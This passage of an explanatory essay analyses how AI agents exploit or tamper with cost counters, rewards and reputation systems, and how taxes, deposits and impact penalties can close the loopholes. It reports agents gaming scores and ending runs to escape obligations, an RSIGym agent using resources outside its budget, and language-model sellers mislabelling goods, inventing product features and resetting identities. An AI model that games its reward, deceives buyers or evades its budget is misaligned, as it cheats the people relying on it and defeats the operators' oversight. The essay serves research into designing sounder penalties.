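| Saves answers so that it needn't ask twice | Fall | Falls | Honest economising |
| Keeps retrying a request that can't succeed | Rise | Rises | Plain error |
| Packs the work of ten requests into one | Fall | About the same | Exploiting the accounting |
| Resets the counter | Fall | The same or higher | Tampering |

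An agent exploits the way a cost is counted when it lowers the recorded cost without also reducing the harm. Checking this requires measuring harm separately from the record, since an operator who sees only the request count can't tell whether the agent reused saved answers or packed more into each request. The agent doesn't have to intend the exploit, because training can simply make higher-reward actions more likely.

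### Gaming and tampering

The test does not separate the last two rows of the table, because the count falls and the load stays high in both. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two cases for rewards in general. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, such as the code or the stored value. A designer can fix gaming by improving the reward function, but tampering may require better-protected software and hardware. For example, if a website's users can reset its request counter, changing the definition of a request would not help.

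*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a robot that can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. Over 20 random layouts with four dirty cells each, a hand-written program that always hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, and one that always carried it to the bin scored 23.9. The program that hid dirt delivered none to the bin, while the other delivered 3.6 units on average. A neural-network agent trained on the sensor's score in a single layout also learned to hide dirt and delivered none.

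Osei calls this gaming, but it could also count as tampering, because the rug changes what the sensor can see and Leike and colleagues include interference with observations under tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the distinction between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise" for a related reason. If the state includes the effects of tampering, a designer can write a reward function that penalizes tampering like any other action.

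Osei did this by penalizing the agent for each unit of dirt it hid and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. In this small world, the number of penalties always equals the gap between the rise in the sensor's score and the dirt delivered. The retrained agent, which also learned from examples of honest cleaning, hid nothing, delivered two of the four units, and finished the run still carrying a third unit. The method requires the designer to know every way to fool the sensor, which is feasible with six possible actions but much harder in a real house.

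### How often an opening exists

Skalse and colleagues define precisely when such a gap is possible. Stated for costs, let C(π) be the expected recorded cost of policy π and H(π) the expected harm. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

C(π′) < C(π) and H(π′) > H(π)

so that switching to π′ improves the record and makes the harm worse. Exploiting the accounting is slightly broader, because it also covers cases where the harm stays the same.

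Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, one set of rooms never scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Leaving something out of the record can therefore be harmless, depending on what else is left out.

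That example allows only a fixed choice of rooms. Once an agent may also choose at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Nearly every imperfect record can therefore be exploited in principle. Experiments are needed to determine how badly it can be exploited and whether an agent will learn to do so in training, because the theorem covers neither question.

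### Workers who shift income between tax years

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment in a simulated economy, where four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Building a house earns a worker 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action also adds to a worker's labour, and each worker uses reinforcement learning to maximise the benefit it gets from its coins minus its labour.

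A simulation lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the end of each year, a worker pays tax on the coins it gained that year, and its taxable income resets to zero. The government divides the revenue equally among the workers. In a preprint of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) list what each worker observes, including the tax rates, the time elapsed in the tax year and the rate that applies at its income so far. Workers therefore see most of the running record they need to plan around the tax.

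High earners learned to move work, and therefore income, between tax years. By alternating high and low incomes, they had more of it taxed at low rates and paid less tax in total than if they had earned the same average every year. They couldn't hide income, which Zheng and colleagues would call evasion rather than tax gaming. A worker's total income over the ten years was no lower than with steady earnings, so by the test above the workers exploited the accounting.

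Zheng and colleagues compared four policies: no tax, a version of the US federal schedule, a schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and one learned by an AI planner. They did not see the behaviour under the US schedule, where rates rise with income, so it must have appeared under the Saez schedule, the learned one or both. In the four-worker economy, the Saez rates fell as income rose. The learned rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest on either side, so a worker could gain by earning below that range in some years and above it in others.

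Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 40 + 40 = 80. A worker who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 40 + 10 = 50. If the rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 10 + 10 = 20 and the alternating worker pays 10 + 40 = 50.

In the first case, the other workers bear the cost of the 30 coins that the alternating worker saves. When four workers share the revenue, each loses 7.5 coins, so the alternating worker still has a net gain of 22.5.

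This arithmetic also limits what the comparison with the US schedule can show. If rates only rise with income, uneven incomes are never taxed less than steady ones with the same average, whatever the workers do, but even accidental ups and downs save tax when rates fall. It would be stronger evidence of learning if incomes varied more from year to year under the falling rates than with no tax at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, similarly recommends reporting whether an exploit persists after the loophole is closed.

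Despite the workers' tactics, the AI planner's tax policy scored 12% higher than the Saez schedule on equality multiplied by productivity in the four-worker economy. The planner learned its rates while the workers were adapting to them.

### Bunching and spreading

The same reasoning applies to any charge that restarts each period. Let f(x) be the charge on a total of x in one period. If an agent has x in each of two periods and moves an amount k from one to the other, its total charge changes by

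f(x + k) + f(x − k) − 2f(x)

With x = k = 100 in the tax example, this is 50 + 0 − 80 = −30. If f flattens, so that each further unit adds less than the one before, the change is negative or zero, and the agent can gain by bunching its actions into one period. If f steepens, the change is positive or zero, and the agent can gain by spreading its actions out. Timing is irrelevant at all amounts only if the charge rises in a straight line.

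When the penalty rate rises with an agent's total, the agent can also split that total among several records in the same period. Vickrey (1939), in *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes*, notes that families reduced their tax by moving income between members, and proposes combining the family's income on one return and dividing it in fixed proportions. Similarly, a program can split its requests among accounts, and a seller whose record carries a high penalty can switch to a new identity.

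An agent that spreads out its actions to reduce a penalty is not always exploiting it. If a steep charge on requests per minute leads a program to space them out, the peak load falls, which is what the operator wanted. Spacing out doses of doxorubicin doesn't help in the same way, because the danger depends on the lifetime total. Suppose a hospital's record restarted with each course of treatment. Two courses of 300 mg per square metre would count as a risk of 1.5% each (the middle of Pfizer's range), or 3% together. The patient's real total would be 600 mg per square metre, above the 500 at which Pfizer puts the risk at 6 to 20%.

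### Charging on the total across periods

Vickrey proposed cumulative averaging to remove the gain from timing. Each year, the government works out the tax due on all income since a starting year, subtracts the tax already paid and charges the difference. It sets the rates so that a person with a steady income pays the same as before. Over two years, the brackets in the example therefore double in width, and the first rate applies to the first 200 coins.

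| Income in years 1 and 2 | 40% then 10%, separate years | 40% then 10%, cumulative | 10% then 40%, separate years | 10% then 40%, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 200 and 0 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| 0 and 200 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 80 = 80 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

Under the cumulative tax, all three workers receive the same total penalty, so neither bunching nor spreading lowers it. This resembles the general method of Nägele and colleagues, which penalizes each step for the change in a function of the whole run.

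The second row shows that in the year without income, the worker gets a refund of 30 if rates rise with income but owes 30 if they fall. Vickrey proves that, if rates rise with income and don't change over time, a person whose income drops below their average never owes more that year than under ordinary annual tax. The proof doesn't cover rates that fall as income rises, like those in the simulated economy.

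Real taxpayers can also gain by paying later. In a later article, *Tax Simplification Through Cumulative Averaging*, Vickrey gives the example of a person with a 30% tax rate who delays $10,000 of income from December to January. The person keeps the $3,000 in tax for an extra year and earns 8% interest on it, which leaves a gain of $168 after tax. Cumulative averaging removes this gain by treating past tax payments as deposits that earn interest.

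Vickrey's 1939 article works through a return for someone with income of $9,200 in 1937 and $18,500 in 1938:

1. The person paid $252 for 1937. A year's interest at 5% adds $12.60, for a tax credit of $264.60.
2. The two incomes and the interest add up to $27,712.60.
3. A table for two-year totals gives a tax of $1,204.02 on that amount.
4. Subtracting the credit leaves $939.42 to pay for 1938.

At the rates used for Vickrey's table, an ordinary annual tax on the 1938 income would have been $1,065. The person pays less under averaging because the rates rise with income and their 1938 income was unusually high.

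### What the longer record costs

Vickrey's method requires a record of four items for each person: the starting year, the total income so far, the total tax paid with interest, and the latest declared value of the person's assets. The taxpayer copies only the first three from one return to the next. Vickrey estimates that this would add five or six lines to the form. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the equivalent would be a few extra numbers in the state.

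The government's work is harder because it needs a separate tax table for each length of averaging period, so after fifteen years it would have fifteen tables. It also has to value the person's assets when the period ends and decide what happens when people marry or move abroad.

A simpler scheme failed in Wisconsin, which taxed people on their average income over the last three years from 1928 to 1932. When incomes collapsed in the Depression, many people had to pay tax in bad years on money they had earned in good ones, and the state had trouble collecting from those who left. Wisconsin's tax used a longer record but gave no credit for tax already paid. In Vickrey's version, that credit keeps payments in line with current income.

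Under averaging, a person can also gain by moving income across the start or end of the period. Vickrey therefore prefers a period that runs from adulthood to death, with assets valued at each end. The simulated economy could use a single period for all ten tax years. Zheng and colleagues tested only taxes that treated each year separately, so we don't know how their workers would respond to a cumulative tax.

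### The counted unit

Limiting how many units an agent can use gives it a reason to put more into each one. For example, the agents trained by Lamb and colleagues batched their API calls.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) lists ten kinds of loophole in rules and institutions, one of which is manipulating countable units. In another of its examples, hospitals judged by how many patients they discharge send people home too early, and many soon return. Each return gives the hospital another discharge to count. The list draws on earlier literature and supplied ideas for simulated test environments, so it illustrates what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often.

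A limit that counts a poorly chosen unit can fail to control cost even when no agent exploits it. Khan ran the same task with a limit of four turns on models from several companies. The run cost about 28 times as much with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The limit allowed this difference because it counted turns, while the bill depended on the number of tokens and their price.

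The count can also overstate a cost. *StoreBench* (2026) tests agents that run a simulated online shop, where a customer's complaint closed only if a single refund was large enough. An agent that repaid the full amount in instalments therefore still had an open complaint on its record. This happened with 4,965 returns before the developers noticed. A running total of refunds would have recorded them correctly.

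### The reset date

An agent may avoid a penalty if its record resets or its run ends before the penalty is charged. Clients exploit such resets when they send bursts of requests just before and just after the boundary between two counting windows. The wash-sale rule blocks a similar tactic in tax.

*StoreBench* had two such loopholes, which its developers found by auditing 756 trials and searching the code. Ending a run cancelled all open orders without a fine and left them out of the shop's reliability score. In 478 trials, the agent escaped at least five obligations this way. That count is a better measure of the loophole's size than of exploitation, because an agent that simply reached the end with orders outstanding would also have benefited.

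The other loophole was in the score for keeping the shop running. The developers divided this score by the number of periods the agent had played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods could still get a perfect score. About 97% of trials had perfect scores, but the agent quit in only 16 of those, and most agents earned the score by staying.

The developers now keep an automated test for each exploit and run it whenever they change the code. This prevents an old loophole from returning unnoticed, but someone still has to find each new one.

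### Resources nobody counts

An agent can also reduce its recorded cost by switching to something that isn't recorded. If the rules allow the substitute, the agent is exploiting the accounting, and the designer can respond by counting the substitute too. If the rules forbid it, the agent has bypassed the record, which is closer to tampering, and the designer needs to restrict access more tightly.

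In *RSIGym* (October 2026), Meng, Du and colleagues report that they stopped one run in which an agent used resources outside its budget and excluded it from their results, which cover 41 other runs.

Resources can go uncounted without the agent choosing it, as when a dose record omits related drugs. A designer can often fix this by counting what was left out, without first deciding whether anyone exploited the omission.

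### How common is it?

Ordinary overspending is much better documented than agents exploiting how costs are counted. In tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget on about a third of tasks even though it was shown its spending so far. Khan documented repeated retries and late cost checks, which also lead to overspending without any such exploitation.

Poor planning explains other failures. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asks agents to turn their abilities into reusable tools that take little compute to run, all within a token budget. When the researchers let the agents continue past the budget, some produced substantially better results, so those agents had run out of tokens before finishing useful work. An agent skilled at exploiting the budget would have had less trouble finishing within it.

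Rates of exploitation vary too much between models and tests to give a general figure. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of tool-using agents in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can increase exploitation, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the benchmark did not specifically test penalties that accumulate over an agent's actions.

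The comparison with overspending is also skewed because overspending is easier to detect. An overrun appears in the spending record, so researchers can count it automatically. Successful exploitation leaves a record that looks fine, so finding it requires a separate measure of harm or someone to read through the runs. Osei had such a measure because the simulation tracked every piece of dirt, and Zheng and colleagues could compare each worker's tax with the tax on a steady income. Few studies of language-model budgets measure anything beyond the counted cost and task success. Overspending is probably the more common problem for today's agents, but the available figures don't show how much more common it is.

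## When does reputation work as a penalty?

Buyers keep a record of a seller's past conduct, and the penalty for cheating is the business the seller later loses because of that record. The penalty is larger when the seller expects to keep trading for a long time and can't easily abandon the record.

### The basic condition

Suppose an honest seller earns a premium v in every period, meaning the extra profit from having a good reputation. A seller who cheats gains g once and loses the premium from the next period onwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the seller gives to the next period's money compared with this period's. The lost premiums are then worth

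δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

so cheating does not pay if

g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

With g = 10, v = 2 and δ = 0.9, cheating gains the seller 10 but loses them 18, so honesty is more profitable. The weight δ also has to reflect the chance that the seller stops trading for unrelated reasons. If that chance is 10% per period, δ falls to 0.81 and the loss to about 8.5, which makes cheating more profitable.

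The same premium can therefore deter a busy seller but not an occasional one. Resnick and colleagues measured a premium of 8.1% for an established eBay dealer. If that premium lasted forever, a dealer with δ = 0.99 between sales would lose about eight times the price of an item by cheating, far more than the dealer could gain by keeping one buyer's money and sending nothing. Someone who sells rarely, with δ = 0.9 between sales, would lose only 73% of the price.

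### Before the ratings appear

The condition assumes that buyers react in the next period. If they see ratings two periods late, the seller in the example can cheat three times before anyone responds. The gains are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, while the delay reduces the value of the lost premiums from 18 to 14.6. Cheating is then profitable, although prompt ratings would have prevented it.

A new seller has a similar opportunity because a few ratings reveal little. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) use a model fitted to eBay data and a survey to estimate that buyers have a more than 95% chance of correctly identifying a seller's type after 25 transactions. A busy shop may complete that many within days, but the buyers in those transactions take the risk of dealing with a seller whose type is still uncertain.

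### When little is left to lose

A seller who will trade for only T more periods can lose at most T premiums, which in the example are worth 18 × (1 − 0.9^T). That is 10.3 with eight periods left and 9.4 with seven, so the seller starts cheating when seven remain. Buyers who know the closing date will stop paying the premium for those seven periods. The seller then has less to lose with eight periods left and cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

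An uncertain closing date prevents this unravelling. Another remedy is to let owners sell the business name when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect its reputation until the end. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a model of this by the economist Steven Tadelis.

There is some evidence that eBay sellers behave worse shortly before they leave the site. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed the histories of individual sellers and found that they received more negative feedback just before leaving than over their whole time on the site. Sellers who cheat before they leave would produce this pattern. However, sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave, so a supplier problem or an illness may have led to bad feedback and then driven the seller out.

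A seller whose record is already bad can also have little to lose. When sellers received their first negative rating, their weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings had much less effect, and they arrived 25% faster. A penalty that shrinks after the first offense encourages bunching, as with the falling tax rates in the previous section, because a seller who no longer has a clean record loses less by cheating again. The faster arrival fits that explanation, though a seller with continuing supply problems would show the same pattern.

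### Replaceable identities

Suppose the seller in the example can buy a new identity for 3 and regain full standing at once. Cheating then costs 3 instead of 18, so it is profitable, and the seller can do it again in the next period. In an earlier version of their work, Cabral and Hortacsu suggest that eBay sellers with bad records may leave and return under new names, and that good sellers may build up favourable feedback by buying items instead of selling them. If a rating doesn't separate feedback for buying from feedback for selling, this second practice exploits the accounting, because it improves the record without showing how the person treats buyers.

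Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers. If a new identity earns no premium for its first k periods, a cheat who starts again loses k premiums plus the price of the identity. To outweigh a gain of 10, k must be at least 8 when identities are free, but 5 is enough when they cost 3.

Honest newcomers also bear this penalty because buyers cannot distinguish them from returning cheats. With k = 8, each honest newcomer gives up premiums worth about 10.

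Friedman and Resnick asked whether a better rule could avoid that drawback. In their model, each player meets a random partner every period and chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Some players leave after each period, and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent and no more than half the players leave each period, everyone can cooperate by treating newcomers well and punishing only those who broke this rule in the previous period. If players can change names for free, an offender can return as a newcomer to avoid punishment. Full cooperation is still possible under a harsher rule, where a single defection makes everybody defect forever, but one malicious player or one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

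Friedman and Resnick prove that when their model includes a small share of malicious players or occasional mistakes, no rule can sustain much more cooperation than one that makes newcomers accept poor treatment for a while. This harm to honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as identities are free.

Charging for an identity helps, but the fee keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. Encryption keeps the identifier separate from the person's real name, so members of a health forum, for example, could stay anonymous and still have a reputation to lose.

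### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

The basic condition treats the gain from cheating as fixed, but a seller with a better reputation often receives larger orders and can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for AI agents that handle other people's money under identities their operators can abandon. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of money it handles. A cheating agent takes a share θ of the money and starts again with little or no reputation.

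With a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70% and δ = 0.9, an agent that handles 100 per period earns 6 each period, which is worth 60 in total, counting the current period. Stealing brings in 70 at once. If starting again costs 50, stealing leaves only 20, so the agent does better by staying honest.

When the agent handles 1,000 per period, honest income is worth 600 and stealing leaves it with 650. The agent therefore behaves well until it handles more than 500, then steals. These figures omit any income under the new identity, which would make stealing attractive at even smaller amounts.

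Whether the temptation grows with reputation depends on how the stealable share compares with future fees. In the simplest version of the model, where reputations change extremely slowly and there is no deposit, it grows if

θ(1 − δ) > f

In the example, the left side is 0.07, which is more than the fee of 0.06, so a better reputation makes honesty less attractive. With δ = 0.95, the left side falls to 0.035, which is less than the fee, so a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. A platform therefore can't assume that an agent with a long clean record is safe to trust with larger sums.

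How a platform updates ratings also matters. If the latest rating has a weight of 1%, the worst possible rating lowers a perfect score of 1 only to 0.99, so a cheat keeps nearly all its business. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing the cheat to start a new record generally makes cheating worthwhile in fewer situations. Their results come from a mathematical model and simulations, not data from real agent markets.

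### What language-model sellers say and do

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All twenty agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A high-quality item cost 4 to make and sold for 8, while a low-quality item cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller who labelled a low-quality item as high quality could earn a profit of 6, instead of the 4 from an honest high-quality sale. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and then rated the seller.

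In every round, the researchers also asked each seller multiple-choice questions about what it would do in various situations. They kept these questions out of the sellers' memories so that the answers would not affect later trading.

| Situation in the question | Share of answers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|
| The final round | 100% |
| A bad record, with a new identity available | 63.4% |
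| The start of the market, when buyers see no history | 43.4% |
| A chance to cut prices and build up a rating quickly | 23.2% |
| A delay before ratings appear | 16.2% |

These figures measure stated intentions in hypothetical situations. For example, the question about new identities described every seller as having committed fraud and collected many bad reviews, whether or not this was true.

The sellers cheated less in the market than their answers suggested. Low-quality items labelled as high quality made up 26.2% of the units they listed. They reset their identities in about 11 of the 100 decisions in each run.

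The largest gap between answers and behaviour concerned the final round, where every answer favoured selling low quality. In a separate set of runs, the ten sellers together made about 48 low-quality items in the first round but only 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last. They could have made 90 per round, and their instructions identified the last round. The high first-round figure might mean that sellers were exploiting the opening, but it includes honestly labelled items.

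This market also gave sellers no financial reason to protect their ratings. Buyers could afford everything on offer and the platform fixed the prices, so a bad rating didn't reduce sales or income. In the basic condition, v was zero. A seller could earn 54 per round from nine falsely labelled items, compared with 16 from four honestly labelled high-quality ones.

Lei and colleagues point out that a seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every item from the first round. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the threat of losing business deters GPT-4o. The sellers' instructions suggested that good ratings might attract buyers, and they cheated far less than was most profitable under the actual payoffs.

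### Cooperation when agents can choose their partners

A bad reputation did put agents at a disadvantage in the experiments reported in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used a system called RepuNet with 20 agents running on the small model GPT-4o mini. The agents wrote evaluations of one another, passed them on as gossip and decided which partners to keep.

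The researchers tested the system in a game like Friedman and Resnick's, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent had to trust another to share the returns. The table shows the rate of cooperation over the last five rounds.

| System | Cooperation game | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
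| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperative agents formed tight groups and cut ties with defectors. Gossip added little. In the energy-saving programme, about 90% of gossip was positive, so it rarely identified bad partners.

The conditions favored reputation as a penalty. Agents kept the same identities, and each run stopped once cooperation had settled, so agents had no fixed final round to exploit. The system also prompted agents to reconsider their own reputations after every encounter, which may have encouraged cooperation apart from the risk of losing partners.

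### Getting an agent to respond to lost sales

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which language-model sellers wrote product listings and competed for customers. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of the features they added were false, even when the sellers were told to be honest. A prompt to reconsider accounted for most of the difference in the experiments.

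The platform in this simulation never learned which features were true. It saw only complaints, including some from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. The researchers designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, c sets the overall strength, and τ is the rate of complaints that the platform forgives. They set τ to about 0.075 and λ to about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 5% of buyers loses nothing. At 15%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation near zero.

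The penalty rises with reputation because the simulation assumes that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each false claim produces fewer complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89% without the forgiveness threshold.

Low-rated sellers reached fewer customers, so the penalty protected buyers even from sellers who kept lying. But losing reputation and sales barely changed what the sellers wrote unless the researchers also added a note after each fall in reputation. The note, which didn't mention honesty, reminded the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them.

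When the note stayed in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. Generic notes added at the same moments had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the note after a seller's reputation recovered, the seller started inventing features again.

Explaining the reputation rule in every prompt didn't work nearly as well. The sellers wrote about correcting themselves, yet about half the features they added were still false. So a designer who tells an agent its rating and correctly describes the penalty still has to test whether the agent's behaviour changes.

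Yang and colleagues also told sellers to exploit the forgiveness threshold by lying just enough to stay below it. The sellers misjudged how much they could lie, lost reputation and misled 24 to 35% of buyers. A seller that calculated perfectly would have kept its reputation and misled only 2.3%. That figure rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common, because the platform then has to forgive more. The tests used models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the stronger models of late 2026 may calculate the threshold better.

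### Deposits that a seller can forfeit

A deposit makes part of the penalty independent of future business. The seller leaves an amount S with a third party, which takes it if a buyer proves that the seller cheated. If this happens with probability q and the lost business is worth L, cheating does not pay when

g ≤ L + qS

In the example where identities are easy to replace, g is 10 and L is 3. A deposit of 7 is enough if cheating is always caught, and 14 if it is caught half the time. The deposit deters cheating on the first sale and the last, provided the third party holds it until buyers have had time to check what they bought. A seller who is caught cheating doesn't get the deposit back by taking a new name.

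Lei and colleagues tested deposits called "truth warrants". A seller could stake 8 on a claim of high quality, and the buyer could pay 1 to challenge it. A successful challenge turned the seller's profit of 6 into a loss of 2. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, the seller's expected profit from a false claim is 6 − 8p, which is less than the honest profit of 4 when p exceeds one quarter.

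With warrants available, deceptive sales fell from 13% of items (45.8 of 357 per run) to 3% (14 of about 462). Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

The threat of losing the deposit can't fully explain this improvement. Warrants were optional and buyers bought everything, so a seller could cheat without a warrant and keep the full profit of 6. The description of the warrants may have pushed sellers towards honesty. Warrants would give sellers a stronger financial reason to be honest if buyers refused goods advertised as high quality that had no warrant, since honest sellers get the deposit back and cheats risk losing it.

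The results also varied with the messages sellers received. After a message about rising fees, deceptive sales averaged 7.4 per run without warrants and none with them. After a message about rivals cutting prices, they averaged 9.8 without warrants and 8.0 with them. Each average covers only five runs, which differed widely, so it is uncertain whether warrants are less effective when rivals cut prices.

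Deposits cost honest sellers the income they could have earned by using the money elsewhere. If the agent in the earlier example, which handles 1,000 per period, has to deposit 200 that could otherwise earn 3% per period, its honest income falls from 60 to 54 per period, worth 540 in total. Stealing would bring in 500 after the lost deposit, so honesty is more profitable even if a new identity is free, as long as the agent would earn less than 40 in total under that identity. But Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into quality, because each additional unit of business earns them less.

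Taking a seller's deposit also requires better evidence than penalizing the seller through reputation, because buyers who suspect a seller can go elsewhere without proving anything. In Lei and colleagues' market, buyers always learned the true quality of what they bought, so they could prove that a claim was false. Yang and colleagues' platform had only complaints as evidence, so seizing deposits would sometimes punish honest sellers.

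If a platform uses both reputation and deposits, waiving the deposit for agents with long, clean records is risky when a good reputation brings them larger sums to handle, because those agents may have the most to gain from stealing. A deposit proportional to the money an agent currently handles, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, grows with the amount the agent could steal.

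## How should a penalty for side effects count what was already done?

The penalties discussed so far penalize things that somebody chose to count, such as doses, requests or complaints. But a robot that carries boxes across a room can do damage that nobody thought to list, such as breaking a vase in its path. An impact penalty is meant to cover all such side effects by penalizing the agent for changing the world, so that it makes only the changes its task justifies.

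To measure a change, the designer needs something to compare the world with, called a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of this form:

r(s_t, a_t) − λ × Δ(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1})

Here b_{t+1} is the baseline state, and the deviation measure Δ is how far the actual state is from it. The weight λ sets the penalty per unit of deviation, as a Lagrange multiplier does for a constrained quantity. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette accepts the penalty because the reward is larger, but it will take a few extra steps around a vase to avoid the penalty for breaking it.

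### Three baselines

Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. The usual choices are:

- The starting-state baseline, b_t = s_0, is the world as the agent found it.
- The inaction baseline, with b_0 = s_0 and b_{t+1} = N(b_t), is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, b_{t+1} = N(s_t), is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

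The baselines differ in how much of the agent's history they take into account. The inaction baseline b_t has to be tracked over time with its own update rule, like the remaining budget. An agent can take the same action in the same state at two different times and pay different penalties, because the state the world would have reached without the agent's actions has changed in between. Adding b_t to the state makes the penalty Markovian again. The stepwise baseline doesn't need to be tracked, since N(s_t) follows from the current state, but it takes everything the agent did earlier as given.

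The inaction record, which tracks what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, is hard to keep when chance plays a part. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock the vase over, and should avoid breaking it the rest of the time. This requires the record to include the same random events as the real world. A simulator can replay those events, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this outside a simulation.

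### The vase on the conveyor belt

In an example from the 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a single reward for taking the vase off the belt.

Suppose the run lasts 20 steps, the reward is 50, and an untouched vase breaks at step 5. If the agent takes the vase off and later puts it back, the vase breaks at step 8. Let Δ be 1 whenever the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other, and let λ be 2. For the stepwise baseline, assume that the comparison includes the vase's eventual fate and that each action that changes this fate adds a penalty of 2.

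| Baseline | Never touch the vase | Save it | Save it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −32 | 50 | 24 |
| Inaction | 0 | 18 | 44 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 48 | 46 |

Under the inaction baseline, the vase is broken in the comparison world from step 5 onwards, so an agent that saves the vase is penalised 2 at each of the 16 remaining steps. Putting it back reduces this to three steps, and the agent still keeps the 50. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the rescue only once. Putting the vase back would change what happens to it a second time and add another penalty of 2, so the agent leaves it alone.

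The starting-state baseline gives the right result here, but the −32 is a sign of a problem. An agent that does nothing is penalized for a breakage it had no part in, so it has a reason to prevent any change, whoever causes it. If the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner instead, the agent gains by removing the dish before the diner can eat it. The 2018 paper calls this interference.

### What happened in the gridworlds

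Krakovna and colleagues combined the baselines with three kinds of deviation measure. Unreachability measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Relative reachability averages, over all possible states, how much harder each is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Attainable utility averages, over a set of goals, how much the agent's best achievable score differs between the current state and the baseline.

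They trained agents with every combination on small grid worlds, including the sushi belt, the vase belt and a room where a box blocks the way.

| Task | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Agents took the dish, except with unreachability | No interference | No interference |
| Vase | Vase stayed safe | Five of eight versions put it back, and a sixth sometimes did | Vase stayed safe |
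| Box | Only unreachability led agents to push the box into a corner | Same | Same |

The two versions that never led the agent to offset under the inaction baseline penalized it only for making states permanently unreachable. The agent can put a vase back on a belt, so taking it off incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset. Whether the agent offsets therefore depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline.

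In the box task, pushing the box into a corner traps it permanently, while pushing it aside leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either move, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both. The penalty would also be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

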